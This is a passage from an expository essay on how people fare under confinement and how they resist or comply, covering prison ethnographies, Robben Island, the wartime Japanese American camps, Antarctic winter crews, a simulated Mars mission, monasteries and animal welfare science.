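Researchers can too easily use Scott's idea to explain any behaviour. If they treat open anger as rejection and calm obedience as hidden anger, no behaviour could count as evidence that people accept their situation. The idea is useful only when researchers can find out what people say and do away from those in power.

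### Holding staff to their own rules

The sociologist Thomas Mathiesen, in *The Defences of the Weak* (1965), reports on two years of observation and interviews in a Norwegian institution for preventive detention. He compared its inmates with those in American prisons, where researchers had described a code of solidarity against the staff. The Norwegian inmates had little solidarity, and instead of opposing the staff's values they criticised the staff for failing to live up to them, which Mathiesen called censoriousness.

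An inmate acting alone can criticize officers for breaking the prison's own rules. He might point out that the rules promise a weekly visit and that officers have cancelled two in a row. According to Crewe's summary, individual prisoners could influence their custodians considerably this way, despite their weak position.

The tactic works only if the officer believes that the rule binds him and covers this prisoner, or fears someone else who believes it, such as a governor, an inspector or a judge. If nobody with power over the decision cares about the rule, the officer learns from the complaint only what the prisoner wants. Censoriousness also works best for getting what prisoners are already owed under the norms. A prisoner can use it to get a cancelled visit back, but not to get out of a lawful sentence.

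Two incidents at Wellingborough, the English prison that Crewe studied, show the strength and limits of appealing to a prison's own norms. One prisoner got soy sauce added to the list of goods for sale by arguing that it was an ethnic product and that leaving it out was a race issue. Another asked repeatedly through the proper channels for visits with his wife, but staff shortages kept delaying them, and he eventually became violent in the hope of seeing a governor. He agreed that staff had to punish him. Staff agreed that the prison had a duty to maintain prisoners' relationships, but their acceptance of that duty had not got him his visits before he became violent.

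### Compliance under soft power

Wellingborough was a medium-security prison for about 520 men. Crewe spent ten months there, interviewed 72 prisoners and 20 staff, and later developed the research into a book, *The Prisoner Society* (2009).

Experienced prisoners said that officers had become more reasonable and prison life more civilised, but that the prison now controlled them in less obvious ways. Under a scheme introduced in 1995, well-behaved prisoners could earn a television, extra visits and more spending money. One man said the prison only gave people things it could take back. Psychologists and probation officers wrote reports that affected when prisoners got out. Some men said they would rather be hit than have a damaging comment on file, because a beating was soon over.

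This soft power is a source of what Crewe calls "tightness", and it meant that staff rarely needed to use force. Nearly all prisoners complied, but for different reasons.

| Type of compliance | Approximate share | Reason for complying | Response to grievances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 1 in 5 | Felt they deserved prison and wanted to change | Complained politely or said nothing |
| Fatalistic or instrumental | Half | Saw no alternative, or wanted privileges and early release | Grumbled in private or used official procedures cautiously |
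| Detached | 1 in 15 | Wanted a refuge from drugs and had little interest in rewards | Had few grievances once their basic needs were met |
| Strategic | 1 in 4 | Wanted to get out quickly and thought open defiance was foolish | Resisted in secret |

Men in the strategic group told staff what they wanted to hear. One expressed sympathy for his victims at a sentence-planning meeting but felt none. Another said he came across as polite and compliant in his reports, though staff might suspect that he had just disabled the windows. Others stole from the kitchens, dealt drugs or set off fire alarms.

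Crewe had keys to the whole prison and spent months getting to know people, so he could see more than the public transcript. But prisoners could also put on a performance for an interviewer. High-status prisoners were more likely to manipulate the system, and they presented this as strength. Those who complied sincerely rarely gained status, so a man who had given in might prefer to tell a researcher that he was only pretending to comply. Crewe also acknowledges that some men fitted several types and that their views could be inconsistent.

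### Robben Island

The apartheid government of South Africa held many of its political opponents, including Nelson Mandela, on Robben Island. The prisoners went on hunger strike, worked slowly in the quarry and complained formally about their treatment. Over the years they won better food and clothing, opportunities to study and eventually an end to quarry work.

The prisoners had help from outside. The Red Cross inspected the prison, the opposition politician Helen Suzman visited it and raised their complaints in parliament, and campaigners abroad kept attention on them. It is hard to say how much the prisoners would have achieved alone. Hunger strikes put more pressure on a government when people outside will hear about any deaths. The article *Resisting the Carceral State* (2009) argues that relieving some deprivations takes action by relatives, activists or government, and that even then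 the state typically reasserts its will.

The prisoners on Robben Island also had a shared cause and recognised leaders. Prisoners at Wellingborough had almost none of this. They came and went quickly, most were not political, and each had his own privileges and release date to protect. Better food and treatment had also removed many of the grievances that might have united them. Robben Island is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary prisoners can win. However, internees with a common grievance have organised strikes elsewhere, including in the wartime camps for Japanese Americans.

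### Does resistance make life better?

The Norwegian criminologist Thomas Ugelvik, who did fieldwork in Oslo prison, describes prisoners who secretly prepared their own food. This might improve a man's day in several ways. The food may taste better, cooking fills an hour, he can eat with friends, and he has decided something for himself. He may also enjoy breaking the rule.

These explanations imply different results if the prison provided a kitchen. Prisoners would keep the meal, the company and most of the choice, and would lose only the pleasure of defiance. Many Norwegian prisoners now cook openly, and those in open prisons, who often run their own households, report milder problems than those in closed prisons. This suggests that autonomy is valuable even when prisoners don't have to break rules to get it, although it does not show that defiance has no value of its own.

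Neither Goffman nor Crewe measured whether inmates who resist are happier than similar inmates who don't. If resisters were happier, that might be because cheerful, energetic people have more strength to resist. Distress can also cause resistance, as it did for the man who became violent over his visits. To find out whether resisting makes inmates happier, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, and they would still miss whatever the prisoners hid.

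Secret resistance may protect some people's self-respect, though the pretence it requires can damage other people's. Some of the strategic prisoners Crewe interviewed saw deceiving the prison as a victory and felt that the prison had not broken them. But a man who refused to tell assessors what they wanted to hear said that lying would demean him, and Crewe thinks such pretence may seriously damage people's dignity. Some long-term prisoners who complied resented both themselves and the prison for it.

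### Resistance and friction

Researchers have sometimes described almost any breach of prison rules as resistance. Rubin (2015), in *Resistance or friction*, argues that they have overused the word, and proposes "friction" for people's reactive behaviour in highly controlled environments.

The patient drying his shirt on a radiator may have no quarrel with the hospital. He may just want a clean shirt by morning, as he would in a hotel. The political scientist Fran Buntman, whose book on Robben Island Crewe cites, defines resistance as actions *designed* to dilute, circumvent or eliminate unwelcome power. By that definition, a hunger strike for better treatment is clearly resistance, but washing a shirt probably isn't, unless the patient means it as a refusal to let the hospital run his life.

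Rubin's distinction between resistance and friction is worth keeping. If every broken rule counts as resistance, finding resistance in an institution shows only that it has rules and that people sometimes break them, not whether the inmates object to being there. The distinction is hard to apply because researchers often cannot observe intentions, and one act may have several. A man who steals sugar from the kitchen may want both the sugar and the satisfaction of taking it. Friction is the safer description unless there is separate evidence of what he meant.

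### What underlife depends on

Prisoners do not create these opportunities by willpower alone. Rubin (2016) uses a historical case in *Resistance as Agency?* to argue that the prison regime itself enables and shapes friction and resistance. The hospital and prison studies suggest four main conditions:

- **Gaps in surveillance.** Free places exist only where staff are not looking. After serious disturbances in 1990, British prisons introduced smaller wings, fewer communal areas and more cameras, partly to prevent collective unrest. A keeper who saw everything would leave no free places at all.
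- **Complicit staff.** One Wellingborough prisoner used to exchange favours with an officer and could move freely around the landing as a result. Staff may also overlook small offences to keep the peace. Sykes found that American prisoners had more power than they appeared to have, partly because officers relied on them to help keep order.
- **Goods to trade.** Kitchens and workshops give inmates things to steal, and visitors or corrupt staff can bring in others. An inmate with nothing that anybody else wants has little to bargain with.
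- **Fellow inmates.** Scott thought that hidden transcripts develop most freely among close confidants who share the same experience of domination. A person held alone can still pretend to agree, but he has nobody to trade with, keep watch for him or hear what he really thinks.

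## Confining a whole community: the Japanese American camps

Prisoners and psychiatric patients usually enter an institution alone, leaving their families and jobs behind. In 1942 the United States government confined nearly all the Japanese Americans on the West Coast together, including farmers, shopkeepers, priests, students, grandparents and babies. It charged them with no crime and selected them only by ancestry, so frailty, illness or a criminal past cannot explain how they fared as a group.

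After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, President Roosevelt signed an order on 19 February 1942 that let army commanders remove anyone they chose from military areas. By 1 November, about 110,000 people were in ten camps run by a new civilian agency, the War Relocation Authority (WRA). *Processing Cultural Trauma* (Nagata, Kim and Nguyen, 2015) puts the number confined during the war at 120,000, two-thirds of them American citizens. Most spent one to three years in the camps.

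Age and citizenship divided the residents. The Issei had emigrated from Japan, and American law barred them from becoming citizens. Their American-born children, the Nisei, were citizens, and most were in their teens or early twenties. The Kibei were Nisei who had gone to school in Japan.

The government called the camps relocation centers and the residents evacuees. Many people still say "internment", but that is the legal term for detaining enemy nationals in wartime, and most of these people were not enemy nationals. Densho Encyclopedia's *Psychological effects of camp* distinguishes the ten camps from the Justice Department internment camps, which held about 1,500 Issei, mostly men, whom the FBI had arrested soon after Pearl Harbor. It uses "incarceration" for the ten camps, as many historians now do, though that word usually implies a trial.

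Each camp was divided into blocks that each housed 250 to 300 people. A block had 14 tar-papered barracks, each with four or six rooms, and its residents shared a mess hall, latrines and a laundry. Overcrowding often put more than one family in a room, and at first the washrooms had no partitions. At Poston, in the Arizona desert, summer temperatures stayed well above 100°F (38°C).

The government supplied food, shelter, schooling and medical care, but not to a high standard. *System Failure* (Jensen, 1999) describes shortages of medical supplies, overcrowding and preventable deaths. Some of the harm in the camps may therefore have come from poor provision.

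### What the camps preserved and eroded

Because people were confined with their neighbours, they could rebuild much of ordinary life. They held religious services, ran newspapers and taught judo. Issei women no longer had to cook, and took up calligraphy, flower arrangement and wood carving. Residents also owned and managed the shops as cooperatives, the one activity over which they had nearly complete control.

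Family life changed most at mealtimes. People sat down in the mess hall as they arrived, so children tended to eat with their friends. Fathers had lost their businesses and wages, and their wives could take camp jobs at the same pay as men. According to Densho Encyclopedia, this weakened Issei men's authority at home, but camp jobs made Nisei women more independent and confident. The family decline that many observers saw was partly a loss of status for older men.

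The anthropologist John Embree, who worked for the WRA, described the early effects of confinement in *The relocation of persons of Japanese ancestry in the United States* (1943). Young people who had been drifting away from their parents before the war now depended on them, because the family was the only stable group left. Some would not take a job outside the camps if it meant leaving their families. Parents could evidently lose authority over their children even as the family became more important to them all.

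Work lost much of its value for residents of the camps. Most who worked earned $16 a month, while white employees at Poston earned many times as much. Embree thought people could see little reason to work for that sum, or to study in a barracks school with no future ahead of them. The Rohingya refugees who gained so much from a dull job, by contrast, earned good money by local standards. Many Japanese Americans had owned farms or shops until a few months earlier, which they sold in a hurry, often at a loss.

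Different observers could see the same behaviour as admirable or demoralised. The WRA had not provided any means of making furniture, so people built it from scrap lumber. Densho Encyclopedia counts the furniture as evidence of resilience, while Embree saw taking the lumber as petty theft by people who would never have stolen before.

### Self-government under a veto

The War Relocation Authority (WRA) at first planned camps that would support and largely govern themselves. Its policy of May 1942 promised "an equitable substitute for the life, work, and homes given up". The WRA's *Community Government in War Relocation Centers*, an official history, explains that this plan failed because outside businesses did not want competition from camp industries, farmers wanted the residents' labour, and the agency itself decided to move people out of the camps and back into ordinary towns.

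Under the rules the WRA issued that August, an elected council could make regulations about minor offences, license businesses and administer funds. But the project director, who ran the camp, could cancel any regulation he thought exceeded the council's functions. The WRA kept control of food, housing, jobs, police and the fire service.

All adults could vote, but only citizens could hold elected office. Officials feared that councils of aliens might oppose the war, and wanted to show the Nisei that their citizenship still meant something. The Nisei were only a third of the adults, so the rule put inexperienced young people in office over their parents. Residents soon found ways round it. At Granada, in Colorado, the Nisei block managers all resigned after the administration agreed to appoint Issei in their place. The WRA later dropped the rule.

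At Heart Mountain, in Wyoming, the commission that drafted the camp's charter concluded that the arrangement was not real self-government and that they should not ask for more. Its members preferred to leave final responsibility with the War Relocation Authority and have a limited voice guaranteed in writing. In other camps, many residents took little interest in the councils.

The head of the WRA's community government section had every reason to present the councils as a success, but he conceded in the official history that the system produced "a rather thorough and efficient institutionalization of the population".

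### Strikes, riots and refusals

The strike at Poston, which Densho Encyclopedia's *Poston strike* recounts day by day, began with an attack on a suspected informer. On 14 November 1942 a group of men beat Kay Nishimura unconscious with a pipe, and staff detained George Fujii and Isamu Uchida as suspects. Other residents feared that the two suspects would face an unfair trial outside the camp. The elected council asked to handle the case itself and resigned when the acting director refused.

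Residents then formed a committee with one Issei and one Nisei from each of the 36 blocks, and on 19 November the largest of Poston's three units stopped work. Strikers kept the hospital, mess halls and fire service running and picketed the police station in eight-hour shifts. Staff considered calling in the army but decided against it. The strike ended on 24 November with an agreement to release Uchida for trial in the camp and give residents a say in which of them got administrative posts. The trial never took place. An Associated Press report, Seattle Times' *M.P.'s End Fight at Jap Camp* (1942), had already announced that military police had ended the disturbance.

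Alexander Leighton, a psychiatrist and anthropologist who led a research bureau at Poston, made the strike the starting point of *The Governing of Men* (1945). He saw it as a revolt by the Issei, who wanted to rule their children rather than be ruled by them. The WRA thought the strike had probably been a healthy release of emotion. But Tamie Tsuchiyama, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at Poston, reported that residents increasingly felt the administration had cheated them in the negotiations.

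The historian Gary Okihiro challenged the WRA's favourable view in 1973. He compared the camps to colonies and argued that there had been "a preexistent, underlying layer of resistance potential" before any particular dispute. On his account, the strike was not an isolated outburst by otherwise compliant people. Residents organised quickly, which supports him, but the other two units declined to join, and the strikers' own blocks split almost evenly over whether to accept an earlier offer. A potential for resistance is also hard to disprove, like the hidden anger in James Scott's theory. The strike shows that many residents would act together over a shared grievance, but not how many secretly opposed the administration the rest of the time.

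At Manzanar, in California, a similar dispute ended in deaths. On 5 December six masked men assaulted Fred Tayama, a Nisei, and protests followed an arrest. The project director called in the military police, who fired into a crowd and killed two people. The National Park Service's *Historic Resource Study/Special History Study* notes that people have called the event an incident, a riot and a revolt. Afterwards the administration dominated Manzanar, whereas Poston came out of its strike with a strong community organisation. The decision on whether to call in soldiers probably explains part of the difference, but Manzanar's residents were also more bitterly divided, including over whether to have a council.

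In early 1943 the government gave a questionnaire to everyone in the camps aged 17 or over. It asked whether they would serve in the armed forces and whether they would renounce allegiance to the Japanese emperor. An Issei who renounced Japan might have had no nationality left, so officials had to rewrite the second question. The answers are a poor measure of loyalty, since people could say no out of anger or to avoid separation from their parents, as well as out of support for Japan.

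The WRA nevertheless used the questionnaire to help decide whom to segregate. It moved about 9,000 people to Tule Lake, in northern California, as its director, Dillon Myer, explains in *Strike at Tule Lake Camp*. A strike began after a truck carrying farm workers overturned. According to the WRA's *The Tule Lake Incident* (1944), the army took control less than a month after the last trainload of segregated people arrived. Martial law lasted several months.

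About 20,000 people across the camps applied to go to Japan, and about 8,000 went. Densho Encyclopedia reports that many applied because of extreme pressure from other residents, especially at Tule Lake, so the number of applications is not a reliable count of the people who wanted to leave America.

The government began drafting Nisei again in early 1944. Fujii, one of the two men whose arrest had started the Poston strike, protested the draft and was tried for sedition, but the court acquitted him. Others refused to report for induction, and many of them went to prison.

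### Why people hesitated to leave

From October 1942, people could apply to leave if they had a job or another means of support outside the exclusion zone. The WRA wanted about 7,500 to go each month. In April and May 1943, only about 2,000 a month left, out of nearly 106,000.

Embree wrote an article that year called "Resistance to Freedom", and he had already suggested one explanation for this resistance in his account of relocation. Residents got food and shelter and had no responsibility for decisions about the community. Some were losing their initiative and coming to depend on the government, a condition he called wardship. He warned that many might never leave, whatever opportunities they had. Wardship is much the same idea as the dependency syndrome that aid workers later saw in refugees.

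The War Relocation Authority's *Evacuee Resistances to Relocation* (1943) also says that camp life had stunted people's initiative, but most of the 12 reasons it gives for staying are ordinary worries. People had lost their savings and heard that the only jobs were domestic or unskilled. They feared discrimination, and stories of it kept reaching the camps. Young men who might be drafted did not know whether their parents and wives could then return to a camp. People also found it hard to believe the agency's next promise, because it had told them the camps would last for the whole war and then urged them to leave.

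Several facts help to separate dependence from fear and loss:

- The Nisei were readier to leave than the Issei, although both had lived on the same rations for the same time. Provision alone cannot explain that difference. But many Issei had been close to retirement and had lost what they had built up over 20 or 30 years.
- When the army moved the boundary of the exclusion zone, some Arizona residents of Poston could go home, and few did. This counts against the claim that people were simply waiting for their home areas to reopen. It fits dependence, but also fits fear, or having no farm to return to.
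- Residents had been in the camps for about a year at most. Barton described institutional neurosis in patients who had spent two years in hospital, and people who organised strikes and cooperatives do not resemble them.

As in the psychiatric hospitals, selection may also have made the people who stayed look more dependent, because the young, the confident and the unattached probably left first.

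Another explanation is that residents were reluctant to give up their position and community in the camp, which is different from depending on government rations. A block manager or judo teacher had a position in the camp and would have none in Chicago. He also lived among people who had been through the same experience, and outside he would be part of a small and unpopular minority.

Fear and loss seem to explain most of the reluctance to leave the camps, with the new community there as a second cause. Dependence may have mattered for some older people, but the evidence is mainly officials' impressions. The older people's worries were also realistic. Most Issei were too old to restart their careers after the war, and a few, without work or a sense of purpose, killed themselves after release.

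#### Anthropologists on the staff

Embree and Leighton both did their research for the people running the camps. Embree's *Causes of Unrest at Relocation Centers* (1943) began as a memorandum to the WRA's director after the trouble at Poston and Manzanar. According to Densho Encyclopedia, Leighton and John Collier, head of the Office of Indian Affairs, agreed that Leighton's bureau should recommend ways to prevent more such incidents.

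Critics object that this work helped officials control people who should not have been confined. It also encouraged the researchers to treat reluctance to leave as an administrative problem, and it affected what they could learn. Residents who were beating suspected informers had good reason to be careful around anyone taking notes, so the researchers may often have heard only what Scott calls the public transcript.

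*Evacuee Resistances to Relocation* criticises prejudiced staff and traces much of the residents' insecurity to the removal itself, so the analysts were not simply apologists. Their descriptions of mess halls and wages agree with later accounts, but their claims about residents' motives deserve less trust.

### Effects in later life

Gwendolyn Jensen's *The Experience of Injustice* (1997), which PBS's *Health Impact* excerpts, found that former internees' risk of cardiovascular disease and early death was 2.1 times that of people who had not been interned. Jensen also found that Nisei Californians died 1.6 years earlier than Nisei in Hawaii, where the government did not remove Japanese Americans en masse. But this comparison used residence as a stand-in for internment, and California and Hawaii differed in many other ways, including how much hostility Japanese Americans faced.

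*Essays on Childhood Conditions and Adult Economic and Health Outcomes* (2014) addresses part of this problem by linking camp records to dates of death and using a difference-in-differences design. This design compares the gap between age groups among internees with the same gap in Hawaii, which cancels out any lasting difference between the two places. Males confined in their first four years of life died about two years earlier. The method still assumes that nothing else affected small children differently in the two places.

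Some harm may have reached the next generation. *The Intergenerational Health Effects of Forced Displacement* found that incarcerated mothers had less healthy babies, even though they were more likely to get prenatal care, invest in education and have jobs.

The psychologist Donna Nagata has studied how the camps affected families. Virtually all Nisei avoided discussing the camps after the war, and many of their children, the Sansei, knew only that "camp" was something painful from before they were born. In Nagata's 1993 research, the vast majority of Sansei felt that the incarceration had affected their lives, and those with an interned parent reported low self-esteem, pressure to assimilate and loss of the Japanese language. Nagata, Kim and Wu (2019) treat the incarceration as racial trauma in *The Japanese American Wartime Incarceration*. These accounts are good evidence of how people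 understand their family history, but weaker evidence that the camps caused these effects, because Sansei also grew up with discrimination unrelated to the camps.

Arellano-Bover (2022), in *Displacement, Diversity, and Mobility*, found that internment, surprisingly, raised average earnings in the long run. The study used census details to predict who had been interned, and compared changes in their earnings with those of Japanese and Chinese Americans who had not been. ICPSR's *Male Japanese Americans Responses to Internment During World War II Positively Affected Their Career Earnings Later in Life* puts the gain at 9 to 22 per cent of expected income, 5 to 15 years after people left the camps.

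The likely reason is that people who had lost their jobs and homes had to choose again, and some chose better-paid occupations or moved to places with better prospects. They may also have learned about other kinds of work from the mix of people in the camps. If so, the gain came from being displaced and meeting different people, and years of living on government supplies did not prevent it. This is evidence against a lasting loss of initiative, at least among those young enough to start again.

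But the result depends on the comparison group, and comparisons with Hawaii have pointed to lower earnings. Even if internees did earn higher wages, they may not have ended up richer, because they had lost property and years of income.

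## Confinement that people choose: Antarctic crews, submarines and monasteries

Unlike the Japanese Americans who were forced into the camps, people who winter in Antarctica, serve on submarines or enter monasteries apply to do so. As in the camps, they live and work in one place with the same people, keep to a common timetable and see little of anyone else. Goffman counted ships, barracks and monasteries among his total institutions, yet many people who enter them do well.

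Five features might explain why. These people consented to go in, and some can leave if they change their minds. They usually share a purpose with those around them, and they often know when their confinement will end. They are also a selected group, because they put themselves forward and somebody judged them suitable. The settings combine these features differently:

| Setting | Consent at entry | Right to leave | Shared purpose | Known end date | Selection |
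|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic winter crew | Yes | Only when flights resume | Usually | Yes | Strict |
| Submarine crew on patrol | Usually | Only when the boat returns | Yes | Roughly | Strict |
| Simulated Mars mission | Yes | At any time | Yes | Yes | Strict |
| French Foreign Legion | Yes | Yes, at low cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monk or nun under final vows | Yes | Yes, at high cost | Yes | No | Years of trial |
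| Conscript | No | No | Official only | Yes | Mainly fitness |

### Winter in Antarctica

Darkness and weather prevent travel to the American station at McMurdo from February to August, and to the South Pole station until October. Palinkas's *On the Ice* draws on data from more than 1,100 Americans who have wintered in Antarctica since 1963. These crews found isolation and confinement harder to live with than the cold. At McMurdo and the South Pole, they complained of constant gossip and lack of privacy, and spent as much as 60 per cent of their leisure time alone in their rooms.

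Most crew members had some symptoms of what researchers call winter-over syndrome. Among those interviewed about the 1989 winter at McMurdo, 64 per cent slept badly, 62 per cent felt depressed, 52 per cent had trouble concentrating or remembering things, and 48 per cent were more irritable than usual. The symptoms were mostly mild, but about 5 per cent of winter crews develop a psychiatric disorder that needs treatment. USC's *Polar Expeditions Take Toll on Mental Health* reports that a review in *The Lancet* by Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld gives the same figure for polar expeditions generally and says that most people enjoy the challenge. That rate is no higher than in the general population, but as *The Psychologist* points out, these people had already passed a demanding screening.

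The best evidence on lasting effects comes from the US Navy. Between 1963 and 1974, more men volunteered for the winter and passed medical and psychological screening than the stations could take. Palinkas compared 328 men who wintered at six small stations with 2,396 qualified volunteers whom the Navy sent elsewhere. Over an average of 5.4 years, the winterers had 20 per cent fewer first hospital admissions. They also had 36 per cent fewer admissions for mental disorders, though that difference could be due to chance.

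Everyone in both groups had volunteered and passed the screening, so neither consent nor formal selection can explain much of the difference. The study makes it unlikely that a winter in Antarctica does lasting harm to people of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the winter improved their health, because the Navy did not assign places at random and may have given them to the most promising men. The winterers also had 73 per cent fewer admissions for tumours, and it is hard to see how a winter in Antarctica could prevent cancer, so the two groups probably differed in some way before anyone left.

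Palinkas also found that men at the harshest stations had fewer mood symptoms, apart from poor sleep, than men at milder ones. He takes this as a sign that some people thrive on a challenge. But tougher men may have asked for the harsher stations, or the Navy may have sent them there.

More recent research suggests that some of the calm in winter crews is a kind of shutting down. The University of Manchester's *Antarctic researchers enter a state of ‘psychological hibernation’, study finds* describes it as a way of coping with constant darkness, isolation and confinement. It resembles the emotional numbness of some long-term prisoners, so an expeditioner who reports little distress in midwinter is not necessarily doing well.

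### Six men on a simulated flight to Mars

Six healthy men lived in sealed modules in Moscow for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011, to simulate a flight to Mars and back. The Russian, European and Chinese space agencies had selected them, and they had trained together. They were paid and could quit at any time, but none did. Basner, Dinges and colleagues tracked their sleep, gave them weekly tests and questionnaires, and reported the results in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (2014).

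The crew's mean depression score was low, at 2.2 out of 100, but one man reported some symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks, and in eight of the 74 weeks they amounted to mild or moderate depression. Another developed insomnia that got worse as the mission went on, and he made most of the crew's lapses on a test of alertness. Together these two reported 85 per cent of the conflicts. Two others reported little distress, but their sleep schedules no longer matched the rest of the crew's. One lived on a 25-hour day and the other split his sleep between night and daytime. Only the remaining two showed neither disturbed behaviour nor distress.

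The men who reported no distress may not all have been as well as they said. Before the mission, the crew took a test of how far people present themselves in a flattering light. The man with depressive symptoms scored 25 out of 100 and the other five scored between 56 and 81, so he may have been more candid than the others rather than unhappier.

All six men had consented, could leave, shared a purpose, knew the end date and had passed selection. These five conditions cannot explain why the men fared so differently, since all of them shared the same conditions, and the conditions did not protect everyone. Basner and colleagues attribute more than half of the variation in the men's answers to stable differences between the men.

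Shorter simulations may be a poor guide to longer ones. A 105-day pilot for the same project found no change in stress levels or sleep patterns, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, a paper on a later habitat experiment.

### Monasteries

Monks and nuns promise to stay for life, so an end date cannot be what makes their confinement bearable. For *The politics of monastic life* (2020), the sociologist Mikaela Sundberg interviewed 40 people about life in Cistercian monasteries, most of them in the order's strict branch, the Trappists. Full members vow to remain in one community, to put aside their own will and obey its superior, and to live by the Rule of Saint Benedict. They own nothing, and their families can usually visit only once a year.

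Newcomers pass through several stages before taking final vows, during which they have no vote and must show that they can obey. Superiors turn away people with psychological problems that would make community life difficult, and often ask others to leave. Sundberg estimates that about half of those who enter leave before becoming full members. The people who take final vows have therefore tried the life for years and found that it suits them.

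After that, leaving is possible but hard. A full member has to send a request to the Holy See in Rome, and would leave with no property and few outside contacts. An easier option is to move to another monastery, if both communities agree. Of the 27 French communities, 13 had members who had moved in this way, usually after a conflict.

Monks also have more say than their vow of obedience suggests. They elect their superior, who usually serves until the age of 75, and vote by secret ballot on whether to admit new members. Many want more influence over daily decisions than the superior allows, but one monk told Sundberg, "An abbey is not a democracy… Thank God!" Another monk was unhappy under a new abbot who decided everything himself, and discussed with the abbot whether he could spend a year in a different monastery. The decision was slow to come, and the monk left without permission after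 about ten years in the community. Several others left the same monastery, but he was the only former monk in the study, so Sundberg's account comes almost entirely from people who stayed.

#### How long monks live

Death records include monks whether or not they are content, at least until they leave. Luy (2003), in *Causes of Male Excess Mortality*, analysed the mortality of more than 11,000 Bavarian nuns and monks between 1890 and 1995. The monks lived considerably longer than other German men, and the nuns outlived the monks by a year at most.

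In *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks*, Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy (2024) compared mortality by rank among 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959. Padres had university degrees and often held the leading positions, while brothers worked as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. Outside monasteries, men with less education die earlier, but the study found no statistically significant difference in survival between padres and brothers in any of the six birth cohorts.

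An earlier study by Luy's group found that monks lived longer than other men mainly because less educated monks had low mortality. Highly educated monks lived about as long as highly educated men outside. This weakens the objection that monks live longer only because monasteries reject sick applicants, since health checks should have given educated monks an advantage too. Safer jobs, secure housing, equal medical care and close company are more likely explanations, although we cannot tell from the records which of them mattered.

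So decades under a fixed routine and a vow of obedience do not necessarily shorten a man's life, even if he is near the bottom of the hierarchy. However, these orders had more contact with outsiders than Trappists do, and the men's long lives do not show that they were happy.

#### Institutions people enter to be remade

A monk gives up his possessions and takes on new clothes and a new way of life, much as Goffman's inmates did. This was an assault on the inmates' selves, but the monk joins because he wants it. Scott, in *Total institutions and reinvented identities*, calls such places reinventive institutions, which people join voluntarily, discarding their old identities to improve themselves.

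People who choose such a place are still controlled, and much of the control comes from other members, who watch and correct each other. Scott calls this performative regulation. A member who wants to seem committed may then find it hard to admit, even to himself, that the life is making him unhappy. Enthusiastic accounts from current members warrant the same caution as a prisoner's assurance to a parole board that he has changed.

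### Separating the five features

A known end date does not seem to be essential. Monks have none, and they live long lives. A date can even be discouraging. At the South Pole, mood was worse in the second half of the winter than in the first, which Palinkas attributes to people realising that they had as long to go as they had already served. Basner and colleagues found no similar slump in the third quarter of the Mars simulation. An end date probably matters more to people waiting to return to a life elsewhere, such as prisoners hoping for release, than to monks who are already where they want to be.

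A monk who loses his faith is a harder case. He still has his room, meals and companions, and he once consented to all of it. But the prayers that fill his day now have no point for him, and after 30 years he may have no money and nobody to go to. The departures Sundberg describes were mostly about conflict and authority, so they do not show how such a man would fare.

Navy construction workers in Antarctica provide closer evidence about purpose. By 1989 a civilian contractor had taken over many of their jobs, and they depended on the civilians' goodwill for tools and workspace. Many complained that they had no clear mission and felt they had lost some control over their work and lives. This happened even though they had volunteered, passed the screening and knew when they would go home, so purpose seems to matter in its own right. However, they lost purpose and control together, and Palinkas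 reports their complaints without measuring their distress separately.

The right to leave matters most when something goes wrong. A station doctor told Palinkas about two members of a winter crew who had serious family problems at home and could not leave until the late-winter flights. By then, the doctor said, they had become "vegetables, basket cases", and their attention and memory were so poor that others had to take over some of their work. The family trouble could have made them ill anywhere, but being unable to do anything about it probably made them worse. A submariner with similar news from home might also have to wait until the end of the patrol. In an earlier simulation in Moscow, by contrast, a crew member left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's celebration.

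The option to leave also makes the remaining group look healthier, because the people coping worst can go. In monasteries, this selection after entry removes about half the newcomers.

Selection before entry is harder to assess. Palinkas studied 119 people who wintered in 1989 and found that almost nothing measured beforehand predicted who would become depressed, except how depressed they already were. This does not show that screening is useless, because it had already excluded the people most likely to break down. In *Seleksjon av personell til overvintring i Antarktis* (2005), Orre, Eriksen and colleagues gave psychological tests to 290 applicants for British bases and withheld the results from the selectors. This kept the tests from influencing selection, but the study still could not show how the rejected applicants would have coped with a winter.

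People who choose confinement differ from people who would refuse it, so the evidence cannot separate the effect of consent from the effect of selection. Comparing volunteers with conscripts does not solve this problem. If conscripts are more miserable, it may be because the army forced them to serve, or because most of them dislike army life and would have been miserable even if they had volunteered. A fair test would compare volunteers with conscripts who would have volunteered anyway.

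Initial consent also doesn't guarantee contentment, and people can become content without it. The Foreign Legion takes only volunteers, yet Sundberg notes that many of them leave. *The prison as a reinventive institution* describes prisoners who never agreed to be confined but came to commit themselves to the prison and call it a good influence on their lives. Whether a person still endorses the arrangement may therefore matter more than whether he agreed to it at first. But later endorsement has the same problem as consent, because the prisoners who come to value prison may be the ones it happened to suit.

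## What captive animal welfare science measures and finds

Animal welfare science, which covers farms, homes, laboratories and zoos, is the only established science of beings kept by a more powerful species. Researchers can't ask a zoo animal whether it accepts captivity, so they have to judge how it is doing from its body and behaviour.

### Three ideas of welfare

People who talk about an animal's welfare may mean three different things. *Alternative Practices in Organic Dairy Production and Effects on Animal Behavior* credits the distinction to Fraser and colleagues, who published it in 1997:

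- biological function: the animal is healthy, grows and breeds normally, and copes physically with its surroundings;
- affective state: the animal feels well, or at least is not afraid, in pain or distressed;
- natural living: the animal can behave as its species evolved to behave.

Protecting animals from harm can conflict with letting them behave naturally. A caged hen may have fewer parasites than a hen outdoors and is less likely to be eaten by a fox, but she cannot scratch the ground or bathe in dust.

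Function and feeling correspond roughly to what researchers measure in human inmates. Natural living is the closest of the three to freedom, but a keeper could give an animal a fairly natural life while keeping it confined.

According to *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking*, scientists now widely accept that function and feeling are parts of one system, since illness causes suffering and fear affects the body. These two ideas and natural living once seemed to be rivals. *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices* gives natural living a more modest role, as a benchmark for judging what human restrictions do to an animal. That seems sensible, because keepers should not reproduce the starvation and disease that are part of life in the wild.

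### From the Five Freedoms to the Five Domains

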